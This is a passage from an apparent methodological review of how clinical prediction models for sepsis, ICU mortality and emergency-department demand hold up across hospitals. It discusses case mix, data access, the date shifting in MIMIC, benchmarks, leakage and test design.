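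Local medical habits can cause concept drift. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a blood test only when they suspect sepsis, while another hospital gives the test to everyone. At the first hospital, having a test result at all is a warning sign. A model that relies on that sign will rank patients badly at the second hospital, even if sepsis affects the body the same way at both.

Methodologists have developed several ways to separate these effects. Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues proposed calculating what the AUROC would be at the new hospital if the model were correct there:

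1. Use the model to predict a risk for each patient at the new hospital.
2. Ignore the real outcomes and draw artificial ones at random, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the event in 20% of the draws.
3. Calculate the AUROC for the artificial outcomes, and average it over many draws.

A model's AUROC at a new hospital can be compared with a benchmark, which is the AUROC it would have there if its predicted risks were correct. The difference between the AUROC at the original hospital and the benchmark is due to case mix, and the difference between the benchmark and the real AUROC at the new hospital is due to incorrect predictions, apart from chance.

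For example, suppose that hospital A's patients fall into three equal groups with risks of 5%, 20% and 60%, and hospital B's into three equal groups with risks of 15%, 20% and 30%. A model that predicted each group's risk correctly would have an AUROC of 0.80 at A and 0.60 at B, counting ties as half. That fall of 0.20 would be due entirely to case mix. If the model scored 0.55 at B, 0.20 of the fall would be due to case mix and only 0.05 to the model.

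Another approach is to train a model of the same type on the new hospital's data and measure its accuracy. Thomas Debray and colleagues also checked how different the two groups of patients are by training a separate model to predict which hospital each patient came from. If that model can't distinguish the groups, the external validation is close to a repeat of the original test. If it distinguishes them easily, a good validation result is much stronger evidence that the original model works in new settings.

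A model can score higher at a new hospital than where it was trained and still do worse there than a locally trained model. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), a sepsis model trained on eICU, a database of intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston database. A model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824, so sepsis was easier to predict in Boston, and the eICU model fell well short of the accuracy possible there.

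Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting such a locally trained "oracle" whenever there are enough patients. This standard is demanding because a local model can also use patterns in local habits that no imported model could have learned. The comparison is still the relevant one for a hospital choosing between buying a model and training its own.

### Intensive care models in new hospitals

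Some of the best evidence on moving models between hospitals comes from intensive care, because several large databases are open to researchers. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021), an early multinational study, used data from 156,309 stays in the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. It excluded treatments such as antibiotics from the inputs, so that the model couldn't rely on signs that a doctor had already started treating sepsis.

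One team trained neural networks to predict sepsis on four databases with matching inputs. The average AUROC was 0.847 when they trained and tested a model on the same database, but 0.761 when they instead combined the models from the other databases. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 39% to 29%, and the median warning time fell from 3.7 hours to about 1.8. The team adjusted these figures to the same sepsis rate of 17%, so a difference in how common sepsis was can't explain the fall in correct alarms. Differences in how the databases identified infection may explain part of it.

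Rockenschaub and colleagues extended this to three outcomes: death in intensive care, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They used 334,812 stays from four databases, and the patients differed greatly between databases. In the Dutch database, 72% of the admissions with a known type were surgical, and 15.8% of the patients eligible for the mortality task died. In eICU, 79% were medical, and 5.5% died.

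The largest fall in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch database and tested on eICU. Models trained on either American database tended to lose less accuracy elsewhere, especially on the other American database. Training on three databases and testing on the fourth usually worked about as well as training on the best single database, which is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which database will produce the best model for it. There were exceptions, such as kidney injury in the Swiss database, where a local model had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.683 for a model trained on the other three.

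The team also tried five training methods that were supposed to make models more general. None was consistently better than ordinary training. One of them raised the Swiss kidney injury result from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered the result on each of the other three databases, in one case from 0.804 to 0.656.

#### Newer and larger models

Larger models trained on more data have not removed the problem. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) presents a model trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on outside databases, including eICU and the Swiss one. The average AUROC was only about 0.65 without further training, but rose by 0.20 to 0.25 after further training on local data. Most of the original shortfall must have come from the model's poor fit to the new databases rather than from case mix, since the patients themselves were no easier to predict after the extra training.

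In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, to predict the next event in a patient's record. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, they had the model generate 50 possible futures for the patient and counted how many included that event. On new patients from the same health system, the model was as accurate as models trained for each task separately.

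They then tested the model without retraining on 5,000 stays from MIMIC-IV and 5,000 from eICU. Over the 17 tasks that they could score in all three datasets, the average AUROC was 0.830 in the original dataset, 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in eICU. The conventional models also got worse, so the drop wasn't specific to the new method.

The AUROC fell more in MIMIC-IV, which comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the same state as the training hospitals, than in eICU, whose stays came from 133 hospitals across the United States. Distance from the training hospitals is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will perform elsewhere. Missing inputs may explain part of both drops, because the team couldn't translate imaging orders, procedures, notes or diagnoses from the outside databases into the codes the model used.

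#### Vital signs travel better than hospital routines

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, examined which inputs remain useful for prediction in a new hospital. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike then tested the models on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in the eICU database. Each row of the table adds inputs to those in the row above.

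| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital, later years | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| How the measurements varied over 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| When and how often staff took them | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the measurements improved the predictions everywhere. A rising heart rate or a falling blood pressure presumably means much the same thing in any hospital. The timing of the measurements helped only in Boston. Nurses may check a patient more often because they are worried or because the unit's rules require it, and a model trained at one hospital can't distinguish the two at another. When Pike gave each eICU hospital equal weight, adding the timing made the predictions slightly worse.

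However, timing as an input did improve predictions when Pike trained the models on eICU instead, both at eICU hospitals that the models had not seen and in Boston. It still helped after Pike cut the eICU training data to 7,762 patients to match the earlier training set. This suggests that the variety of hospitals in the training data mattered more than the number of patients.

Many studies still lack such tests. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis patients, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies. Several developed a model on one of two databases, MIMIC or eICU, and tested it on the other. Rockenschaub and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass this test and still do badly in Europe.

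### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, and its measured accuracy has varied widely. Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released the model in 2018. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. In outside evaluations, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

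*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of these evaluations, covering 922,754 patients or visits, and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The interval describes the uncertainty of the average, not the range a new hospital should expect. An estimated 99.7% of the variation between results was due to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital.

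Averages for other sepsis models have the same weakness. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, calculated an average AUROC of 0.794 for externally validated models that predict death. Real differences, rather than chance, accounted for 96% of the variation, and the paper warns against treating the average as a general measure of how well such models work.

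A model's accuracy can differ between two hospitals even in a small country. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a simple Dutch model for family doctors, which had an AUROC of 0.80 at a teaching hospital in the south of the Netherlands and 0.70 at an academic centre in the north. The share of patients with sepsis was 37% in the south and 26% in the north, and the hospitals used different definitions of sepsis, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores whether the model itself did worse in the north.

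#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They used 227,091 hospital visits from just after each system switched to the new version, and they defined sepsis the same way at all four. For the last row of the table, they set the alert threshold separately at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

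| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay, all patients | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Sepsis cases that began in the ED | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC was lowest in Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients came from large specialist hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that these patients are more complex, and that sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Case mix probably contributes too, as the formula above describes. At Emory and MetroHealth, half the patients left within about five hours, and many of them must have been easy to recognise as low-risk. Wong and colleagues didn't calculate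 a case-mix benchmark, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 0.82 and 0.92 case mix explains.

There are other possible reasons. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. That removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan but only 10% at Emory. Each health system had also adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it, so the study compares four slightly different models and can't show how accurate the model would be at a hospital that skipped this step.

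The hospitals rank differently by how often an alert is right. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was over three times as common in Oregon, so a flagged patient was more likely to have it. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had stayed as accurate, about half of the patients flagged at MetroHealth would have had it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold.

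Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four health systems. This is good evidence that it is an improvement. But the old version's AUROC at its best site was 0.84, higher than the new version's 0.82 in Michigan. A table with one result for each version, taken from different hospitals, could easily rank the old one first.

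## Who can get the data, and how does that distort the comparison?

Wong and colleagues could test Epic's sepsis model in four health systems because each system had staff who could extract the records and permission to use them. Few researchers have that access. Hospital records are confidential, so most teams study either their own hospital or one of the few that publish data. These limits affect which hospitals are studied, which inputs a model can use and whether others can check the results.

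### Which hospitals get studied?

In *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) took two random samples of 300 clinical AI papers published in 2019 and recorded the country of each dataset. Of the 505 papers that gave a country, 40.8% used data from the United States, 13.7% from China, 6.7% from the United Kingdom and 5.7% from Germany.

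These percentages are rough. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The reviewers may have labelled the two samples differently. One sample includes four datasets from North Korea, presumably an error for South Korea. About 40% of the papers were on radiology and hardly any were on emergency care. Still, the United States came first by a wide margin in both samples.

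*Gender and racial bias unveiled* cites earlier work that found that 70–90% of the patient groups used to train American clinical models came from New York, California and Massachusetts.

ED studies tend to use data from teaching hospitals. In 14 of the 32 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the main site was a single academic ED. Two of those 14 used the same ED, in Boston, because its records are open to outside researchers.

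Intensive care research depends even more on that hospital. In *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) found 1,307 clinical papers that used at least one of four open databases: MIMIC from Boston (all versions), the American eICU database, and one database each from Amsterdam and Bern. eICU appeared in 196 papers, Amsterdam in six and Bern in none, so at least 1,105 papers (85%) must have used MIMIC. The review excluded papers that used an open database only for external validation, which is how researchers often use the two European ones.

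Over half of the 1,307 papers had a corresponding author in China, and 28% had one in the United States. But an author's address is weak evidence of where the patients were treated. A team in Shanghai, for example, may have trained its model on intensive care patients in Boston and none in China.

This selection can distort an average even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a country has 20 large teaching hospitals with 250 ED arrivals a day each and 80 small hospitals with 50 each. By the noise-floor formula given earlier, perfect forecasts would have a MAPE of about 5.1% at the large hospitals and 11.3% at the small ones. The average over all 100 hospitals would be 10.1%. But if 15 of the country's 20 published studies came from teaching hospitals and 5 from small ones, the published average would be 6.6%. A manager whose small hospital had an error of 12% would think the forecasts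 were poor, when they were nearly as good as possible.

Selection also matters for medical AI that is already in use. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of such systems. Of the 164 that gave a location, 95% had patients from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none had patients from a low-income country. Systems used in the country or city where they were developed averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for clinicians judging the same cases. Systems used elsewhere averaged 74.1%, compared with 76.3% for clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

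The fall from 82.9% to 74.1% compares different studies with different tasks, so it doesn't show how much performance a system loses when it is moved. The comparison with clinicians is more informative because the systems and the clinicians judged the same cases. However, the review had to drop 339 of the 510 studies it had identified because they lacked details about the patients or the results.

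### Inputs that other hospitals lack

Some hospitals know how many beds are free at any moment, how many ambulances are on the way or how heavy the traffic is, while others have only the calendar and their own past counts. Of the 32 studies in Wang and colleagues' review, 13 used information on the current state of the ED, such as queues, staffing or free beds. Four used the weather, two used ambulance data and only one used traffic and public events.

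Tuominen and colleagues forecast occupancy at a Finnish emergency department 24 hours ahead. Alenezi and colleagues report that the study's two best models were 9% and 11% more accurate than statistical benchmarks. A hospital without the same data can't assume that switching to these models would bring the same gain.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, a team has to try each method with each set of inputs. These invented errors show why:

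| MAE, patients | Calendar and past counts | Bed and traffic data added |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Boosted trees | 9.8 | 8.9 |

Switching from regression to boosted trees cuts the error by only about 2%, while adding the extra data cuts it by 9%. If a paper reported only the top-left and bottom-right figures, boosted trees would seem to cut the error by 11%. A hospital that already uses regression and can't get the extra data would see only about a 2% reduction from the new model.

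The Norwegian study of ambulance notifications avoided this problem by comparing models with and without the notifications on the same hours. Its result still applies only to hospitals that receive such notifications in time. Having the data in an archive isn't enough. For instance, a database that is updated every night may hold five years of bed records, but a forecast made at noon would need the number of beds free at noon.

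### Results that nobody else can rerun

When a team can't share its records, outsiders can read its method but can't check whether a coding mistake affected the result. They also can't test a new method on the same days, which would be the simplest way to compare the two methods.

Many studies make only some of their data public. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, a 2026 study on predicting kidney injury in intensive care, lists three public databases (MIMIC-III, eICU and one from Amsterdam). An Italian dataset is available on request, subject to an ethics committee's approval. The records from the prospective part, in which the model ran on new patients, are not public, though the researchers may share them if asked. This makes the prospective test, which is the closest to real use, harder for outsiders to repeat than the tests on old data.

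Normally, only a hospital that has bought a closed commercial model can run it. Some researchers have instead built their own version from the vendor's list of inputs and trained it on MIMIC. This can show what kinds of mistakes such a model might make, but any accuracy figure applies only to the copy. Epic's sepsis model got outside evaluations because some of its customers were research hospitals, which again are not typical.

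### Why can't MIMIC be used to forecast arrivals?

MIMIC is free, but researchers must take a course on research with human data and sign an agreement before they can download it. The current version covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).

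El-Bouri and colleagues called in 2021 for a shared dataset on which researchers could compare models of patient flow. They thought the existing version of MIMIC was unsuitable because it focused on intensive care. A few months later, the MIMIC team released the first version of a separate ED dataset, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). It holds arrival and departure times for about 425,000 ED stays from 2011 to 2019, but the dates are not the real ones, which makes it less suitable for forecasting demand.

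American privacy law lists 18 kinds of identifying details that a hospital must remove before its records count as anonymous, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain. Exact dates of care are among them. Deleting the dates would make the records almost useless, so the MIMIC team shifts them instead:

1. Draw a random number of days for one patient.
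2. Add it to every date in that patient's records, which moves them to somewhere between 2100 and 2200.
3. Draw a new number for the next patient.

If a patient has a blood test two hours after arriving and returns nine days later, those gaps stay the same. But three patients who arrived on the same afternoon in January 2013 might now appear in 2118, 2151 and 2186, and two patients who seem to be in the ED together in 2151 may have come years apart.

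The shift therefore destroys the daily count. About 425,000 stays over nine years is 129 a day. Spread over a century, they come to about 12 a day, and the visits on any one date come from unrelated days. Patients from a two-week flu wave in 2013 would be scattered over 100 years. A model trained on these counts would be forecasting a pattern created by the MIMIC team's random shifts.

In the previous version, MIMIC-III, the date shift kept the time of day, the day of the week and the season, according to MIMIC's online documentation. A researcher could find out whether Mondays are busier than Sundays on average, but not whether a particular Monday was busy. MIMIC-IV also gives a three-year period for each patient, such as 2011 to 2013, which is enough to study slow changes in medical practice but far too coarse for staffing.

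The date shift also makes it impossible to tell from MIMIC-IV-ED how many other patients were waiting when someone arrived, although this strongly affects how long people stay. The two studies in Wang and colleagues' review that predicted length of stay from this dataset used inputs such as age, triage level and main complaint, but no measure of how full the ED was. A team using its own hospital's records could have included such a measure.

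Other data owners also shift dates. Researchers looked for signs of this, such as routine check-ups at weekends, at 71 healthcare organisations in TriNetX, an international research network, and 28 of the organisations confirmed that they shifted their dates.

#### A benchmark for individual patients

Shifting the dates does little harm to patient-level predictions, since a model mainly needs to know what happened to one patient and in what order. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used MIMIC-IV-ED to build a public test for such models. The team published the code that selects the patients, cleans the data and defines the outcomes, so that later teams can't differ on these points by accident.

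The study included 441,437 visits by adults with a recorded triage level and set aside a fifth for testing. The models predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital (47% of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the ED within 72 hours (3%). Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.819 for admission and 0.880 for death or intensive care. Neural networks did no better. A simple points score with only seven inputs reached 0.846 for death or intensive care, so most of the predictive value came from a few measurements.

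The benchmark may overstate accuracy, though, because a model could partly recognise the many patients who have visits in both the training and the test data. The test set contains visits by 65,169 people. A fifth of all the patients would be only about 43,000, so the team must have split the data by visit rather than by patient.

The dataset has also changed since then. In January 2023, the MIMIC team withdrew 22,625 ED stays, about 5% of those Xie and colleagues started with, to keep as a private test set. Anyone who runs the benchmark on the current version will get a slightly different set of patients.

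A new benchmark doesn't necessarily add a new hospital. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MDS-ED* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024) is another benchmark for predicting diagnoses and deterioration in the emergency department, but it also uses data from MIMIC-IV, so a method could rank first on both benchmarks and have been tested only on patients in Boston.

*Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)* (Kansal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides data from a second hospital, covering 118,385 adult visits to Stanford's ED between September 2020 and September 2022. These data can't be used to forecast arrivals either, because the dataset shifts each patient's dates separately, keeping only the season, and includes only visits to beds with monitors.

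The Stanford team preserved some of the lost chronological order by publishing a list that assigns earlier visits to training and later ones to testing, with no patient in both. They had to leave out 13,007 visits to do this. Outsiders can use the list to test a model on later patients without knowing when anyone came.

### Which ED counts are public?

Hospitals could publish real daily counts even where they have to hide the dates of individual visits, because a daily total reveals much less about individuals than a patient's record does. Few hospitals do this, so the daily counts from 11 EDs that van der Linden and colleagues assembled, and that Porto and Fogliatto later used, are still unusual.

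Official statistics are mostly weekly or monthly. NHS England publishes monthly attendances for each hospital trust, and Public Health Scotland publishes weekly figures for each hospital. Ten years of monthly data give 120 values per trust, which is enough to study growth and seasonal patterns but not to plan nurse staffing for a particular day. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes the weekly share of ED visits that are for illnesses such as flu. This share can rise because more people come with flu or because fewer come for other reasons, so it doesn't show how many people arrived.

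Researchers must apply for access to more detailed American data. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *HCUP State Emergency Department Databases (SEDD)* contain ED visits from participating states in a uniform format. They cover only visits that don't end in admission to the same hospital, so a researcher who wants all arrivals has to combine them with a separate set of inpatient files.

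### A comparison of three hospitals that don't exist

Because of the shortage of data, *Forecasting Emergency Room Patient Volumes Using Extreme Gradient Boosting* (Huang, Hardin and Prakash, 2025) uses no real patient data. Its subtitle is "A Comparative Study Across Hospitals", but the data are 300 rows of synthetic counts from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, covering 100 days at each of three invented hospitals. The abstract clearly says that the data are simulated, but someone copying the results into a table could easily miss it.

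The team trained XGBoost on the first part of each series and tested it on the last fifth, or about 20 days. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average. XGBoost reached 0.55, 0.69 and 0.81. It cut the errors by over 40% compared with the best baseline at two hospitals. At hospital 101, it cut the MAE by only 18%, from 6.28 to 5.17, although the team writes in the abstract that the reduction was over 40% at every hospital.

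The baselines suggest a more serious problem. Suppose the counts are just random numbers with variance V, so that one day says nothing about the next. The mean squared error of each simple forecast is then easy to work out:

- Always forecasting the average gives V.
- Repeating yesterday's count gives 2V, because both days vary independently.
- Using the average of the previous three days gives V + V/3, or 1.33V.
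- If that three-day average wrongly includes the day being forecast, a third of the answer is already in the forecast. The error is then two thirds of that day's deviation minus a third of each of the other two, which gives (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)V, or 0.67V.

The table divides each reported mean squared error by that of the constant-average forecast at the same hospital.

| Forecast | Hospital 101 | Hospital 102 | Hospital 103 | Expected for random counts |
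|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's count | 2.14 | 2.43 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Three-day average | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.33, or 0.67 if it includes the day itself |
| XGBoost | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 | About 1.00 at best |

These ratios are imprecise because there were only 20 test days, but they are consistent with random counts and a three-day average that includes the count being forecast. It is hard to think of a realistic series in which yesterday's count predicts so poorly and the average of the past three days predicts so well.

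XGBoost used a three-day average as an input too. The paper's figure captions also list today's value minus yesterday's as an input. Yesterday's count was another input, so adding the two would give the exact number the model was supposed to forecast. If the team computed the inputs that way, the high R² comes from leakage, and the differences between the three "hospitals" are meaningless.

The team describe the study as preliminary and call for tests on real data. But van der Linden and colleagues' counts had been public for years by then, so the lack of open data is only part of the explanation. Researchers also need to know which datasets exist and have a reason to prefer them to a file they can download in a minute.

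### Testing models without handing over the records

#### Sending the model to the hospital

A hospital can keep its data and ask researchers to send their programs. The EHR DREAM Challenge tried this with records from the University of Washington's health system. Teams had to predict which patients would die within 180 days of their last visit. They received artificial records to check that their code worked, then submitted their models as packaged programs. The organisers trained and tested the models on the real records behind the hospital's firewall and returned the scores.

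The challenge attracted 345 participants, and 25 teams produced working models, which were trained on data from more than 1.1 million patients and tested on new patients over the following year. The best model had an AUROC of 0.947. This doesn't show that it is better than the model that scored 0.880 on the MIMIC-IV-ED benchmark, because the outcomes differ and the Washington patients presumably included many healthy people who had come for routine appointments.

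This approach would suit demand forecasting well. The records never leave the hospital, so nobody has to shift the dates. But the hospital has to provide computers and staff, and the teams can't look at the data to find out why a model failed. The challenge also used a single health system, so it could only show which model was best there.

#### Hiding the test hospital

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge asked entrants to predict sepsis in intensive care, hour by hour. The organisers published records of about 40,000 patients from two American hospital systems, A and B, for training. They tested the entries on other patients from A and B and on patients from a third system, C, whose data they kept entirely private.

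Each model's score measured how useful its alarms would be. A model gained points for warnings in the hours before sepsis began and lost points for missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that never raised an alarm would score 0.

| Winning entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Hospital system A | 0.433 |
| Hospital system B | 0.434 |
| Hospital system C | −0.123 |
| All test patients | 0.360 |

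In system C, the winning model did worse than raising no alarms at all. It still won because C counted for only about an eighth of the overall score, which was a weighted average. If the organisers had tested only on new patients from A and B, the model would have looked equally good everywhere.

The model may have learned something about sepsis despite its negative score. The score depends on when the model raises an alarm, so a threshold that suits A and B could cause too many false alarms in C even if the model still ranked the patients fairly well. Adjusting the threshold on some of C's patients might have helped, but the entrants had no access to them.

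Testing on a hidden hospital's data is a strong safeguard against tuning a model to the test, but it covers only one hospital. Most later researchers can use only the public part of the data. The review *Investigating computational models for diagnosis and prognosis of sepsis* lists the challenge data as the most popular source after MIMIC. A team that trains on A and tests on B today is doing useful work, but it skips the hidden-hospital test, which the winner failed.

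#### Putting records in the same format

A program written for one hospital's database usually won't run on another's. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model, maintained by an international group of researchers, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), addresses this with a standard set of tables and codes. Once hospitals have converted their records, a team can send all of them the same program and collect only the results. The EHR DREAM Challenge used records in this format.

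The conversion also involves choices, such as what date to give a diagnosis. In MIMIC, diagnoses belong to the end of the whole hospital stay, because staff assign the codes after reading the patient's notes. The reprodICU project, which converts several intensive care databases to OMOP, instead dates them to the end of each intensive care stay to make clear which stay they go with.

Suppose a patient leaves intensive care on Wednesday, returns on Friday and goes home a week later. In the converted data, the final diagnoses appear on Wednesday, so a model that makes a prediction on Friday could use diagnoses that nobody had coded yet. The same model would not have those diagnoses in the original data, and its accuracy would probably be lower.

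A shared format also can't remove the differences in which visits hospitals count, such as those of people who leave before treatment.

#### A legal right to apply for data

The European Health Data Space is a European Union regulation that will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes, including research and testing algorithms. Each country must set up a body to decide on applications. Researchers who get a permit will work with the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that don't identify anyone.

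The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but its rules on research access are not due to apply until 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including health records. Genetic data and a few other kinds follow in March 2031. Until the rules apply, access depends on each country's own laws and on each hospital.

A demand-forecasting team could apply for visit records with real dates from EDs in several countries and count the daily arrivals itself under a single definition. The totals would usually be anonymous enough to publish, except perhaps for very small units, so other teams could test their methods on the same data.

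The regulation won't determine which visits a hospital recorded, and it gives no right to see the code of a commercial model. Researchers will also have to apply for the data and may have to pay fees, which is easier for a large university than for a district hospital. Small hospitals may appear in the data more often than they do now, but the people choosing the research questions could still work mostly at large ones.

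## How do test periods, leakage and baselines change which method wins?

The design of a test can change which forecasting method wins even within one hospital, so better access to data wouldn't settle which method is best. A study of the ED at Tampere University Hospital in Finland has different winners in its preprint and journal versions. The preprint is *Forecasting Emergency Department Crowding with Advanced Machine Learning Models and Multivariable Input* (Tuominen, Pulkkinen and colleagues, 2023). The journal version, *Forecasting emergency department occupancy with advanced machine learning models and multivariable input* (2023), came out a few months later.

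In both versions, the team forecast the number of patients in the ED for each of the next 24 hours, and tested the forecasts on the year from June 2018 to June 2019. These are some of the errors, as MAE in patients:

| Method | Inputs | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Past occupancy | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| ARIMA | Past occupancy | 7.82 | 7.78 |
| N-BEATS (a neural network for time series) | Past occupancy | 6.98 | 6.98 |
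| LightGBM | Past occupancy | 7.10 | 6.66 |
| LightGBM | All | 7.69 | 6.63 |

N-BEATS won in the preprint, where LightGBM with all inputs was not significantly better than ARIMA. In the journal version, LightGBM with all inputs came first, with an error 15% lower than ARIMA's.

The main change was probably retraining. For the preprint, the team trained each model once and used it for the whole test year. For the journal version, they retrained the models every month on the latest 18 months or so of data. They also dropped some inputs and changed how they filled gaps in their data on free hospital beds. But LightGBM improved even when it used only past occupancy, which the changes to the other inputs can't explain.

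Alenezi and colleagues cite the journal version for gains of 9% for LightGBM and 11% for N-BEATS, but those figures come from the preprint. In the journal version, LightGBM gained up to 15% and N-BEATS 10%.

### Testing in time order

The simplest way to split a year of daily counts is at random, with perhaps 80% of the days for training and 20% for testing. This works if the records are independent, but neighbouring days tend to have similar counts. With this split, 64% of test days have both of their neighbours in the training data, and 96% have at least one. A flexible model can then estimate the count for a Wednesday in the middle of a flu wave from the Tuesday and Thursday counts, although a manager planning Wednesday's staffing wouldn't have Thursday's.

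The advantage can be large. Suppose each day's count is the previous day's count plus a random step with variance V. The best possible forecast repeats yesterday's count, which gives a mean squared error of V. If a model instead averages the counts from the day before and the day after, its error is half the difference between two steps, so its mean squared error is (V + V)/4, or V/2. Its RMSE is 29% lower than that of the best possible forecast, but it can't be used for forecasting because it needs the next day's count.

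Rolling-origin evaluation prevents this by imitating real use:

1. Choose a date, called the origin, and fit the model on data up to that date.
2. Forecast the following days, for example the next seven, and record the errors.
3. Move the origin forward, for example by a week, and refit the model with the new data.
4. Repeat until the data run out, then average the errors for each horizon.

In step 3, a team can keep all the old data or drop the oldest days so that the training period stays the same length. Huang and colleagues always trained on the last 365 days, so each model's training data included only one winter. That isn't enough to show whether January is usually busy or was just busy that year.

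The team must also decide how often to refit the model. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* (Vollmer et al., 2021) compared refitting schedules over two years of forecasts at Charing Cross Hospital in London. Linear regression had an MAE of 10.59 both with daily refitting and with none. Boosted trees did slightly better with daily refitting (10.63 against 10.78), but that difference is much smaller than LightGBM's improvement in Tampere.

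### Why is a test of a few weeks fragile?

Suppose method A is better than method B by 0.3 patients a day in the long run. On any one day, the gap between their misses varies around that average with a standard deviation of 4 patients. Over n independent days, the measured gap has a standard error of 4/√n, so the worse method will sometimes win by luck:

| Test days | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the worse method wins |
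|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.07 | 39% |
| 90 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 365 | 0.21 | 8% |
| 730 | 0.15 | 2% |

Real tests need to be even longer, because an unusual week affects several days in a row.

The main test in Madinah lasted 14 days, though with hourly forecasts it included 336 counts. Ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, had an MAE of 3.75 patients an hour, and LightGBM had 3.94. Alenezi and colleagues then repeated the comparison over three whole months:

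| Test period in 2024 | Ridge regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| September | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| October | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| November | 3.79 | 4.17 |

The two methods were equally accurate in September and October, so the regression's advantage comes entirely from November. The team think the linear model predicts better when demand changes, as it did in late November, when arrivals were well above the year's average. They may be right, but one unusual month is weak evidence. The earlier months also weren't a fully independent test, because the team had chosen both models' settings using data up to 16 November. This may have helped LightGBM more, because it had seven settings to choose and the regression had one.

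A longer test is also more likely to include a lasting change in demand. Tuominen, Lomio and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting daily emergency department arrivals using high-dimensional multivariate data*, tested forecasts of daily arrivals in Tampere over 534 days. During the test, in September 2018, a separate children's ED opened and arrivals at the main ED fell, but the random forest's forecasts did not adjust. The team point out that a three-month test, like one in an earlier study by Ekström and colleagues, can easily miss such a weakness.

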